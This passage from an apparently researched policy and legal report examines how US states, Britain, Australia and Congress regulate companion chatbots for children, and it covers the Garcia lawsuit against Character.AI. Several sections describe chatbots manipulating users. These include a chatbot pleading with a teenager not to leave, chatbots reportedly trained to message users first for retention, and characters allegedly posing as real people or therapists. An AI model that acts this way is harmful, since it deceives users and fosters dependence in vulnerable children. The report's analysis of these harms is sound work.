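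Each side claims to be winning. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the code, argues in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attacks on California's child safety laws. NetChoice replies that five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked. It can reach that total by counting the four restrictions on data use separately. The law firm Cooley takes a position closer to the middle in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), describing a narrower order that still blocks several of the Act's most consequential provisions. The case has gone back to Freeman's court, where NetChoice intends to seek a permanent order against the whole Act.

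### Codes in other states

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the terms the court found vague also appear in other states' codes. Maryland's is the clearest example, since it forbids companies to process children's data in ways inconsistent with "the best interests of children". NetChoice has challenged that law too. In November 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because NetChoice had adequately alleged that the limits on data use and dark patterns burdened speech, but did not decide whether those limits were unconstitutional. Maryland is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its courts do not have to follow the ruling on California's law.

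By contrast, the codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the vague terms, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*. EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in the case, thinks California could fix its Act by removing those terms.

Vermont's code imposes a duty on businesses not to use a minor's personal data in ways that cause reasonably foreseeable emotional distress. It also says that the content a minor views cannot establish that distress, which protects the duty from the objection that defeated California's risk reports. This exclusion could remove most of the duty's value for chatbots. If a chatbot's replies count as content that a minor views, the teenager in the goodnight example could not rely on the chatbot's plea, but might still have a claim about how the provider used the teenager's data to keep the conversation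 going.

Neither Vermont's code nor Nebraska's appears to have come before a court. The successful challenge reported in Nebraska concerned a different law, the Parental Rights in Social Media Act, over which NetChoice (2026) sued in May. South Carolina's code requires services to use reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors, including compulsive use and severe emotional distress. NetChoice challenged that code in February 2026. As of August 24, the court had not ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service. New Jersey's code takes effect in 2027.

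South Carolina's case may be the most useful for chatbots because it tests a statutory duty of care. Juries have applied "reasonable care" for generations without courts rejecting the phrase as vague, and a long line of decisions helps explain it. California's Act was weak in how it described the harm companies had to avoid, because juries and courts had no similar history of applying that concept online. South Carolina's law names the harms, but a company could still question how much use counts as compulsive.

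### Why precision creates a different problem

A legislature can fix a vague law by specifying the harms it covers, but the more specific the law is, the easier it is for a company to argue that it singles out speech by its content.

Arkansas passed a law against designs that a social media platform knew, or should have known, would cause a user to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. The state argued that liability depended on results, not content. A federal judge disagreed in 2025, reasoning that platforms could avoid the first three results only by suppressing posts on those subjects, including material that was harmless to most users but might affect a few susceptible ones. Books and films could carry the same material freely. The judge found the law likely unconstitutional, and Arkansas has appealed.

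The lists in companion chatbot laws are more vulnerable to free speech challenges than the Arkansas law in one respect, because they often prohibit specific messages. Enforcing a ban on telling a minor "I'll be lonely without you" requires reading what the chatbot wrote. New York's ban on chatbots voicing personal opinions to minors is broader still. If a court treated the chatbot's output as protected speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny to both bans.

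The state would then need good evidence. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although it recommended legislation. A court might accept that a state can act to protect children before the evidence is certain, but the judges in these cases have repeatedly asked whether filters, parental controls or education would protect them with less effect on speech.

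Some entries on the lists are easier to defend against these challenges. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, and a state can prohibit misleading commercial speech, which might include a chatbot claiming to be human to sell a subscription. Other entries, such as Connecticut's "inappropriate emotional dependence", could face both objections, since a company could argue that the phrase is vague and that preventing such dependence means controlling what the chatbot says.

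An open-ended duty that does not mention speech can still regulate speech in practice, as the Arkansas judge found, even though it looks less vulnerable to the charge of targeting content. If a jury held a provider liable under a duty of care solely because its chatbot had told a child "I'm sad", the provider could argue that the verdict punished that statement.

### Rules on design features

JCOTS advises legislators to target design features instead of content, and courts have viewed some of these rules favorably. The Arkansas judge thought the state could probably ban infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as a user moves down the page, because a "load more" button would give users access to the same speech. But the judge treated like and share buttons as expressive.

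The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in September 2025, in a case on another California law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. It upheld a default setting that stops strangers from seeing or answering a minor's posts, because the setting works the same way whatever a post is about. It found that the limit on showing minors how many "likes" a post had received was likely unconstitutional, because the limit singled out one kind of information.

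By that reasoning, the time limits in California's SB 1119 look fairly secure, since they apply whatever the chatbot talks about. The default that stops chatbots from carrying one conversation into the next also applies regardless of topic, though a company could argue that it prevents the chatbot from giving useful answers. Limits on notifications look less secure. In lawsuits over social media addiction, a federal judge in California held in 2023 that the First Amendment protected platforms' choices about when to send notifications of their own content. A companion chatbot's unprompted "I miss you" is arguably the same kind of message.

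Personalised feeds are the closest comparison to a chatbot trained to keep people talking. In August 2026, a judge refused to block California's restrictions on such feeds for minors, reasoning that the platforms had not shown that the feeds expressed anything, because they only predicted what would hold each user's attention. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge compared a feed to a mirror of the user's own interests. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* also reports that Meta, Google and TikTok failed to get the law halted.

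A state could argue that flattery learned from engagement data also just reflects users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave that argument some support in her *Moody* concurrence, where she questioned whether a platform's use of AI might weaken the link between its decisions and the human choices that the Constitution protects. A chatbot provider has two counterarguments that a social network lacks. Its chatbot generates new sentences, which are more recognisably speech than the order of a feed. And a company that has written detailed principles for its model's character can say that the replies carry out its editorial choices.

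For chatbots, then, design rules avoid both objections only when the regulated feature can be separated from the chatbot's words. The risky features that JCOTS identifies include flattery, human-like presentation and techniques for prolonging a conversation, all of which consist largely of what the chatbot says. A legislature could avoid regulating the words by regulating training instead, for example by forbidding companies to optimise a model for the time minors spend with it. That rule would address the cause of many of the pleas chatbots make for users to stay, without prohibiting any particular sentence. It would not stop pleas that the model learned elsewhere in its training.

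### Challenges to chatbot laws

No one appears to have brought a constitutional challenge to a companion chatbot law. Challenges may come soon, because most of the state laws take effect in 2027 and trade groups often sue shortly before a law begins. NetChoice, for example, sued over Nebraska's social media act less than two months before its start date.

The nearest cases concern other kinds of AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, a general AI law whose requirements NetChoice called vague. In a separate case, xAI failed to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge gave great weight to the state's interest in preventing the harm that sexualised images cause. That harm is very different from any that a chatbot might cause by saying it is lonely.

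A court hearing a challenge to a chatbot law would first have to decide whether the output is speech. FIRE, a free speech group, treats chatbot output like any other expression and has criticised a New York bill that would make chatbot companies liable for misleading or harmful answers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Character.AI used the First Amendment as a defence to injury claims. Free speech advocates also argue that users have a right to receive what a chatbot produces. In the *Garcia* case, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

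If chatbot output is speech, the exemptions in these laws could be enough to trigger strict scrutiny, whatever the laws prohibit. Virginia limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media platform. The limit itself did not depend on content, but the law exempted services devoted mainly to news, sport, entertainment or shopping, so a federal judge applied strict scrutiny. California's SB 243 also distinguishes between chatbots by topic in its exemption for video game characters. Definitions that depend on whether a chatbot can meet social needs are open to a similar argument. Courts disagree about whether covering services for social interaction is enough to make a law content based, and two federal appeals courts have rejected versions of the argument that it is.

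New York's law raises a further difficulty because, like California's design code, it lets a company skip age checks if it treats everyone as a child. In California, the only effect on adults is that companies collect less data about them, and the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that the rule did not restrict content on its face. In New York, an adult who declines the check gets a chatbot that cannot voice an opinion. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that adults have no right to avoid age checks on websites with sexual material that is obscene for minors, but ordinary conversation is not such material.

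The duty to tell users that they are talking to AI is probably the safest part of every chatbot law, although FIRE objects to these reminders too. Courts apply a more lenient test when a state requires a business to disclose undisputed facts, and California's annual count of crisis referrals should qualify for it. The risk assessments in SB 1119 are more vulnerable to challenge. If they require a company to give its opinion on how its chatbot's words might harm children and then change those words, they will resemble the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024.

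## Online safety duties of care in Britain and Australia, and proposals in the United States

California's requirement for risk reports failed in court because it made companies give opinions about speech. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 is based on similar assessments. The Act began as a proposal for one broad duty of care, but Parliament passed a set of narrower duties that did not cover many chatbots. In November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a digital duty of care that covers chatbots. The US Congress has considered several bills but passed none.

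### How one British duty became several

Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed the proposal for the charity Carnegie UK from 2018. They borrowed from the law on workplaces and buildings. An employer in Britain must keep workers reasonably safe, and no statute tries to list every hazard. Woods and Perrin thought a social network should owe its users a similar duty. The company would look for ways its service caused harm, reduce them and check the results, and a regulator would supervise.

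The proposal focused more on how a service works than on individual posts. The Online Safety Act Network, in a submission to an Australian review, explains that early internet law treated online companies as neutral channels for other people's content. That view became harder to hold as the companies took on more functions. It hardly fits a chatbot provider, whose own model generates the messages.

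Woods told a committee of the UK Parliament that she thought this work had inspired the government's 2019 Online Harms White Paper, which proposed an "over-arching duty of care" (Nash and Felton, 2023). By 2023, the bill that followed had gained and lost many sections (Nash and Felton, 2023).

The final Act has separate duties on illegal content and on content harmful to children, rather than a general duty. In 2022, after objections about free speech, ministers dropped further duties on legal content that might harm adults, so the Act offers little protection to an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot.

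People close to the original idea disagree about how much of it survived in the Act. The University of Essex's *Tackling online harms* presents the Act as essentially putting Woods's concept into practice. Carnegie UK's *Is the regime systemic?* argued for restoring the general duty, with the specific duties under it. It argued that a regime based partly on categories of content misses other problems, particularly when technology changes, as has since happened with companion chatbots.

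### From risk assessment to safe harbour

The Act covers "user-to-user" services, where people can post or share content that others may see, as well as search services and pornography sites. A user-to-user or search service must first assess in writing how likely its users are to meet illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess content harmful to them, taking into account features that affect how much time they spend on the service, such as videos that play automatically.

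The provider then takes measures proportionate to the risks it has found and to its own size and capacity, so a small forum need not do everything that Facebook does.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, publishes codes of practice that recommend measures such as age checks and changes to children's feeds. The codes are voluntary in form, and a provider may take other measures if it records what it did and how that meets the duty. But the Act treats a provider that adopts the recommended measures as having complied, an arrangement known as a safe harbour.

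That protection greatly affects what the duty requires in practice. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), an MP worried that Ofcom's draft code for children covered fewer harms than the Act. A provider that followed the code would still be protected, so any harm Ofcom left out of it would in effect drop out of the duty. In Kaplow's terms, the Act sets a standard, but most companies will instead follow the rules Ofcom writes.

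Writing those rules takes time. The Act became law in October 2023, and Ofcom told generative AI companies in a 2024 letter that the first risk assessments were due by mid-March 2025. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027, eight years after the White Paper. American states took less than two years to write and replace their first lists for chatbots.

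### Nash and Felton's criticism, and the case for certainty

Nash and Felton (2024), who had expected a broad law about systems, return to the Act after its passage in *Treating the symptoms or the disease?*. They accept that the Act regulates platform design to some extent, but find that it does not fully adopt this approach and has trouble ensuring proportionality and accountability. They blame a "legacy focus on content controls", which they think may make the Act less effective as services evolve.

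Fraser and colleagues draw on this work to explain how the general duty disappeared. Companies facing an open-ended duty want to know the limits of their liability, so they press legislators to specify what it requires. They argue that in Britain this led to fairly specific rules, with protection for anyone who follows them. A company can then satisfy the law by completing the listed steps, even if it has good reason to think its product is still harming people.

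The Policymaker's *The dangers of pluralisation* describes another drawback of dividing the duty by type of content. A platform has to identify which kinds of harmful content might be on its service before it can assess anything, and by then it has already built the service. A general duty could apply earlier, for instance while engineers are deciding whether an AI companion should react when a user says goodbye.

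The companies' wish for certainty is still reasonable. The Act applies to many services, including some run by volunteers who cannot hire a lawyer to work out what a court might later consider reasonable. A vague duty backed by large fines also encourages companies to remove lawful speech to be safe. Husovec and Al Fihri warned the Australian government that, without clear limits, a duty of care could become a catch-all basis for civil claims over anything a third party does online. They would limit the duty to companies' systems for managing risk and consider explicit exemptions from liability for individual posts.

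That last argument is weaker when applied to chatbots, because a companion's messages come from a model that the provider chose and can adjust, whereas a social network might face claims over millions of posts by strangers. The argument about small providers still applies, and so does the one about caution, since a company unsure of its duty to teenagers may exclude them.

A safe harbour can also be partial. A law could treat following a code as evidence of compliance but not proof, so that a company that knew of a serious risk outside the code could still be in breach. Fraser and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, in which regulators and industry would keep developing guidance on specific risks, but completing a checklist would not prove compliance. They would limit liability using concepts that courts already apply, such as reasonableness and unconscionability (taking unfair advantage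 of someone's weakness).

### The chatbots that the Online Safety Act missed

Parliament designed the Act around services where users see each other's content, but many people talk to companion chatbots in conversations that nobody else sees.

After reports that chatbots had encouraged people to harm themselves, Ofcom published *AI chatbots and online regulation* in December 2025 to explain how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. According to the law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, the Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a user-to-user service, if it works as a search service by drawing on several websites or databases, or if it provides pornographic content. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it interacts only one-to-one, does not search in this way and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom added that it could act only on harms the Act covers,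 and that any wider powers would have to come from the government and Parliament.

These tests have little to do with emotional risk. An app where users publish their own characters for others to talk to is probably a user-to-user service, while an app with one affectionate character written by the company probably is not. A general-purpose assistant that searches the web is covered as a search service, but search is not why people grow attached to it.

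Ofcom's investigation of Novi, which runs an AI character chat service, shows how limited the regulator's powers over such products were. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*, Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain. Ofcom is examining whether Novi used the age checks that the Act requires of services with pornographic material. It would have had no such grounds to investigate an app with the same users and emotional techniques but no sexual content.

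In February 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers through the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Even if fully extended, those duties would deal with only part of the problem. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the provider of a companion chatbot would have to assess and reduce the risk of its chatbot doing so. But telling a teenager that you will be lonely is not a crime, so the duties would still not cover the goodnight example.

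Britain may make more changes. On September 8, 2026, Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, made a statement to the House of Commons on the government's next steps to protect children online (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

If the goodnight app did count as a user-to-user service, its provider would have to assess the risks to children, and the tripling of the teenager's nightly use would be relevant. But the duty to protect children concerns harmful content, mainly kinds that the Act lists, such as material promoting self-harm or eating disorders. The provider would have to consider unlisted content only if it presented a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. That test is close to the one in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and a regulator would have the same trouble finding evidence to meet it.

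### Australia's industry code

Australia's first enforceable rules for AI companions are in a code that has applied since March 2026. Industry associations drafted it, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approved it and enforces it. The code, which Fraser and colleagues analyse clause by clause, covers a very broad class of websites and apps, including generative AI, pornography sites and file storage services. Its requirements depend on what a system can generate, so nobody has to decide whether a product is a companion.

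A provider must assess in writing the risk that its system will produce restricted material, which includes sexually explicit content, self-harm material and instructions for violence. Suitably qualified staff have to do the work, and the provider must be able to show that its method was reasonable. The assessment considers users' ages, how many of them are children and the design of the product. The result places the system in a tier:

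- If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages, restrict access and monitor how well these measures work.
- If the risk is medium, it can choose between age restrictions and safeguards that make restricted output less likely, which it must test and update.

Providers must also accept complaints, employ trust and safety staff, answer eSafety's enquiries and report on compliance every year. These duties give the regulator information about conversations that no outsider would otherwise see. California's requirement to count crisis referrals provides much less information.

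Unusually, the code also covers companies further up the supply chain. Someone can build a companion with an open model downloaded from a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub, or obtained through Microsoft's cloud marketplace. The code requires these platforms to make their customers agree to follow Australian law and the code, to enforce those terms, to take complaints and to report to eSafety. Fraser and colleagues interpret "customers" to include both the developers who upload models and those who build products with them. Connecticut, by contrast, exempted many suppliers of models.

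Fraser and colleagues consider the code the best balanced of the regimes they compare because it combines the industry's technical knowledge with enforcement by a regulator. But they warn that working so closely with companies may make the regulator too sympathetic to them, and that annual reports can become box-ticking.

A larger weakness for regulating emotionally engaging AI is that the code sorts chatbots into tiers by their capacity to produce restricted material. A provider could lower its tier by reliably blocking sexual and self-harm content while its companion chatbot kept pleading with children to stay. The messages in the goodnight example mention neither sex nor self-harm. Fraser and colleagues see a possible remedy in a clause that requires providers to consider eSafety's future guidance when they assess risk, which would let the regulator add emotional dependence without rewriting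 the code. The new statutory duty will replace the code before this remedy can be tested.

### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia's proposed duty of care came from an independent review of its Online Safety Act. The review, led by Delia Rickard, recommended requiring online services to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The government announced such a duty in November 2024 and published a draft bill in September 2026.

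Michael Davis, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, found in an analysis for UTS (2026) that the draft had already lost much of the breadth that Rickard intended. It required services to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", but defined a safe environment for adults as protection from listed kinds of seriously harmful material and conduct, such as sexual exploitation and encouragement of suicide. The list for children was longer and, unlike the adult list, included harmful design features such as endless feeds and recommendation systems.

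Davis expected companies to respond mainly by taking content down, because that is the most obvious way to protect someone from a listed type of material. Nash and Felton made the same complaint about the British Act, and Australia's legislators had the British experience to draw on.

One part of the draft was wider. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that services would have to assess "all reasonably foreseeable risks", not only those relevant to the duty, and take steps to reduce the risks they found. Read literally, this would require the provider of a companion app for adults to consider the risk of dependence. Davis doubted that the requirement would reach that far in practice, because the draft defined safety narrowly. The text supports either reading, and eSafety's first guidelines may matter more than the statute on this point.

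Those guidelines will have a different legal effect from Ofcom's codes. Mallesons notes that following the guidelines may not be enough to guarantee compliance. An Australian provider that meets every guideline could therefore still be held responsible for a risk it knew about and ignored, as Fraser and colleagues recommend. But it will have less certainty than a British provider.

#### The amendment on emotional dependence

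The September draft did not single out companion chatbots. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed adding them, and the government agreed after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of children who regard a chatbot as their best friend. The House of Representatives passed the amended bill on October 28. The new entry in the list of harms to children covers chatbot output or behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot instead of other people, according to the Guardian's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

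This entry fits the goodnight example better than anything in Britain's Act. A chatbot that says it will be lonely is simulating emotional intimacy, and asking the teenager to stay encourages reliance on it. It is less clear that the chatbot has replaced other people, because nothing in the example suggests that the teenager has given up friends or family. The extra hour may have replaced sleep instead. But eSafety would be judging the provider's precautions, so it could argue, without proving what happened to this teenager, that the provider should have foreseen the danger to children in general.

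The amendment also shows how a broad duty comes to include a list of specific harms. Legislators were worried about one kind of harm that the draft might not cover, so they named it. Under Chaney's wording, companies will still have to judge when comfort becomes dependence.

#### Passage and the right to sue

The opposition would not support the bill, so the government needed the Greens to get it through the Senate. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that, in return for their support, the Greens secured a private right of action, which lets people claim damages themselves for harm from social media, AI and other digital services. The draft had provided only for enforcement by eSafety. Parliament passed the bill on November 25, 2026. The Senate's reported changes strengthened enforcement, so Chaney's entry on chatbots probably survived. Telecompaper's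 *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists chatbot providers among the companies the final law covers.

Legal academics quoted by So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, welcomed the right to sue. Tina Popa of RMIT University said the original framework aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation after it happened. With eSafety alone in charge, companies could expect one regulator to develop a fairly consistent view of what the duty means. The right to sue means that judges in separate cases will now interpret the duty too, which Husovec and Al Fihri wanted to avoid.

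Sarah Henderson, the opposition's spokesperson, called the law vague and said it rested on "undefined concepts of harm". That is only partly fair, because critics such as Davis thought the list of harms too specific. The American embassy complained of rigid design requirements that would apply to every platform alike, in a comment quoted in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). The final law combines a general obligation to provide a safe environment with a list of harms, yearly written risk assessments and mandatory tools such as an option to turn off algorithmic feeds.

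Under the draft, the duty would start 12 months after royal assent (the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act), and the industry codes would stay in force until then. If the final law keeps that timetable, providers will have to follow the code on restricted material until about the end of 2027. Mallesons expects some resentment from companies that built compliance programmes around codes only a year or two old.

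### Three federal bills in the United States

The three best-known federal bills aim to protect children from chatbots in different ways. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would create a duty of care, the GUARD Act would impose a ban, and the AI LEAD Act would set a standard of liability for lawsuits. None had become law by the end of November 2026.

KOSA is the oldest of these proposals. Its Senate version would require platforms to use reasonable care when designing their features to prevent and reduce certain foreseeable harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, sexual exploitation and compulsive use. Like the British and Australian laws, it combines a general standard of conduct with a fixed list of harms. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. Senators reintroduced the bill in May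 2025, and a House version published that December left out the duty of care. Smalley describes the effort as stagnant.

KOSA might also repeat the British mistake over scope. It was drafted with social networks in mind, and its definition of an online platform centres on services that mainly provide a forum for user content. The bill also covers games, messaging apps and video streaming. A companion that talks to one person in private does not clearly fit any of these categories, so the provider in the goodnight example could argue that it owed no duty at all. If the bill did apply, three months of lengthening sessions would be useful evidence of compulsive use.

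Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify users' ages. The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. It would be the simplest law to apply to the goodnight example, because the provider would be in breach for letting a 15-year-old use the product, regardless of what the chatbot said or whether it did any harm.

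The ban would remove the benefits of companions along with the risks, including for teenagers who use them to practise social interaction. Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 over a similar concern. The definition would also matter, because a company could argue that it had designed its assistant for general tasks and that any friendship was the user's own doing. If that argument succeeded, teenagers could still use general-purpose assistants, where most emotional conversation with AI already takes place, at least among British adults.

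The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would leave the question to the courts. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for harm, on grounds such as defective design or failure to warn. To show a design defect, a claimant would generally point to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The teenager in the goodnight example could do this easily, since the chatbot could have just said goodnight. But the teenager would also have to prove an injury, and the example contains no obvious one.

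These bills would therefore help at different stages. The GUARD Act would apply when the teenager signs up. KOSA's duty, if it covered the app, would apply to design decisions and to a pattern of use that a regulator might notice. The AI LEAD Act would help only after the teenager had been hurt. Congress could combine them, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, includes a duty of care written for chatbots. There is a separate dispute about how any federal law would affect state chatbot laws.

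### The case for a federal duty

In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) argues that lawsuits come too late, because courts normally get involved only after a child has been harmed. Congress faced the same problem with cars and consumer goods, and responded by passing laws that set safety obligations in advance.

Nonnecke answers the objection that a duty of care would hold back innovation by noting that cars and toys remained large industries under decades of safety regulation, and that the government's five-star crash ratings gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety. Another objection is that a duty would crush start-ups. Nonnecke replies that reasonableness depends on circumstances, so a court would be unlikely to expect as much from a small company as from a large one.

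The second reply is too optimistic. Courts do consider how burdensome a precaution is, but negligence law does not generally accept a lower level of safety because a company is new or poor. The comparison with cars is better. A crash test measures forces on a dummy, and engineers know fairly well how those forces relate to injuries. But nobody has an equivalent measure for a chatbot that makes a teenager dependent over several months.

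Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group where Nonnecke is a policy director, proposed part of that measure on November 30, 2026. *It's Time for Accountability*, by the policy analyst Allie Maloney, proposes that Congress require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when they design, develop and operate chatbots. Companies would have to demonstrate reasonable care by evaluating their products' safety for minors and publishing the results. The duty would apply to companies that develop models as well as those that deploy them, so a laboratory could not leave the whole responsibility to a company that licensed its model for a companion app.

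Maloney argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, because companies can withdraw them and teenagers can move to products with fewer safeguards. Companies also have commercial reasons to prolong use. Maloney cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention".

The main example is OpenAI, which had already tried to do better. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated its ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Maloney thinks OpenAI would probably have caught the problem before release if the law had required risk assessments and imposed a duty of care. That is plausible for this kind of failure, because a tester can reproduce it in a single conversation. Publishing the assessments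 would also help parents and regulators compare products, much as crash ratings help people choose a car.

Evaluations would reveal less about gradual dependence. A company would have to expose teenagers to the risk, or follow those already using the product, to learn how three months of a chatbot's pleading at bedtime affects a 15-year-old. Simulated users could make long tests cheaper, but they would show only how the chatbot behaves, not how its behaviour affects real teenagers.

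The requirement to publish would probably face a First Amendment challenge, though it may be easier to defend than California's risk reports. This is because the share of test conversations in which a chatbot failed to mention a hotline is a fact, while a prediction about how a service might harm children is an opinion. Congress would also have to decide who chooses the behaviours to test. Companies could choose tests that their products would pass, but if Congress named the behaviours itself, it would be adding a list of harms to the duty of care.

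## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Lawsuits are often the only remedy for people who have already suffered harm, though Nonnecke objects that this remedy comes too late. Most of the state chatbot laws are not yet in force, so families who blame a chatbot for a death have relied mainly on negligence and product liability, which judges developed long before chatbots existed. Under strict product liability, unlike negligence, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product no matter how careful the manufacturer was.

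In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered how both apply to an AI companion. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which developed Character.AI, and its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in February 2024. Garcia attached Conway's order to the statement she gave a Senate subcommittee that September (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

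The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case before the court considered the evidence. A judge ruling on such a request must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they could plausibly make the defendants liable. Conway let most of the claims go ahead on that basis, so she made no finding about what Character.AI did or why Sewell died.

### What Garcia alleged

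According to the complaint, Sewell became addicted to Character.AI within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one character, based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that they both became depressed when they were apart. He spent more time alone in his room, left his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media. His parents took away his phone. He found it a few days later and died shortly after the character asked him to come home to her.

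That message is similar to the one in the goodnight example. Garcia's case was much more serious because her son had died and she also alleged sexual conversations and remarks about suicide.

### The basis for a duty of care

To sue for negligence, Garcia first had to show that the defendants owed a duty. In Florida, people generally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody and control of that person, as a hospital does when it admits a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell. Her lawyers argued that its control over an app aimed at minors was enough, but Conway found that they had cited no legal authority for this.

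Conway accepted a different argument. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others. The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. The complaint made many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, including that Google researchers had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to text from a language model. Conway reasoned that by releasing Character.AI to the public, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and therefore owed a duty to reduce it or to ensure sufficient precautions to protect others from it.

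This basis for a duty is broad because it does not depend on whether the user was vulnerable at the outset, the company promised to look after anyone, or the relationship was one of trust. Most providers of AI companions would probably owe a duty on the same reasoning, since research on attachment to chatbots is now easy to find. But this reasoning does not establish what a provider has to do, which a court would decide only when it considered breach.

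The failure of the custody argument may matter for the duty of loyalty. Conway declined to extend a duty based on a special relationship to a new kind of relationship without precedent. A user who asked a court to treat a chatbot company as a fiduciary would be asking for a similar extension, and the court might also refuse if the user had no statute to rely on.

### Defects in design and objections to ideas

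The strict liability claims raised a harder question, because they apply only to products. The legal text that Florida's courts follow lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products but does not define the word. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service.

Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In 2002, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim that blamed video games, films and internet material for several killings, and another court had earlier taken the same view of *Dungeons & Dragons* books. However, a Florida trial court ruled in 2022 that the Lyft app was a product, in a case brought by someone whom a Lyft driver had hit. The claim alleged that the app had distracted the driver and did not concern any idea the app expressed.

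Conway applied the same distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the app was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. She also complained about the content of the conversations. Conway accepted that the conversations might be what ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made them possible.

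Age checks and reporting tools are easy to classify under this distinction, but human mannerisms are not, because a chatbot displays them mainly through words. A complaint that a chatbot seemed too human is therefore partly a complaint about what it said. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the order, law professor Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman would hold that intangible things are never products.

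Goldman also argues that an app without age checks cannot be defective, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. That argument is weaker now because the Supreme Court has since upheld age checks for sexual material that is obscene for minors, and some of the conversations in Garcia's complaint were sexual.

Claimants can avoid part of the difficulty by focusing on choices the company made before any conversation began. In the goodnight example, the teenager's lawyers would mainly attack the lack of any safeguard against emotional pleas to children, and any training method that rewarded long sessions, rather than the sentence "I'll be lonely". But they would need the company's internal records, and the teenager would still have to prove an injury.

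### Warnings, deception and distress

Garcia also claimed that the defendants should have warned parents. She said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants replied that she had not described any habit of reading warnings or using parental controls, but Conway knew of no authority that required her to describe one at that stage.

Another claim relied on Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, because many characters allegedly insisted they were real people and some presented themselves as therapists. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. Goldman objects that a character's claim to be human is part of the fiction and not marketing. That argument would be more convincing for a character in a fantasy story than for one that poses as a psychologist.

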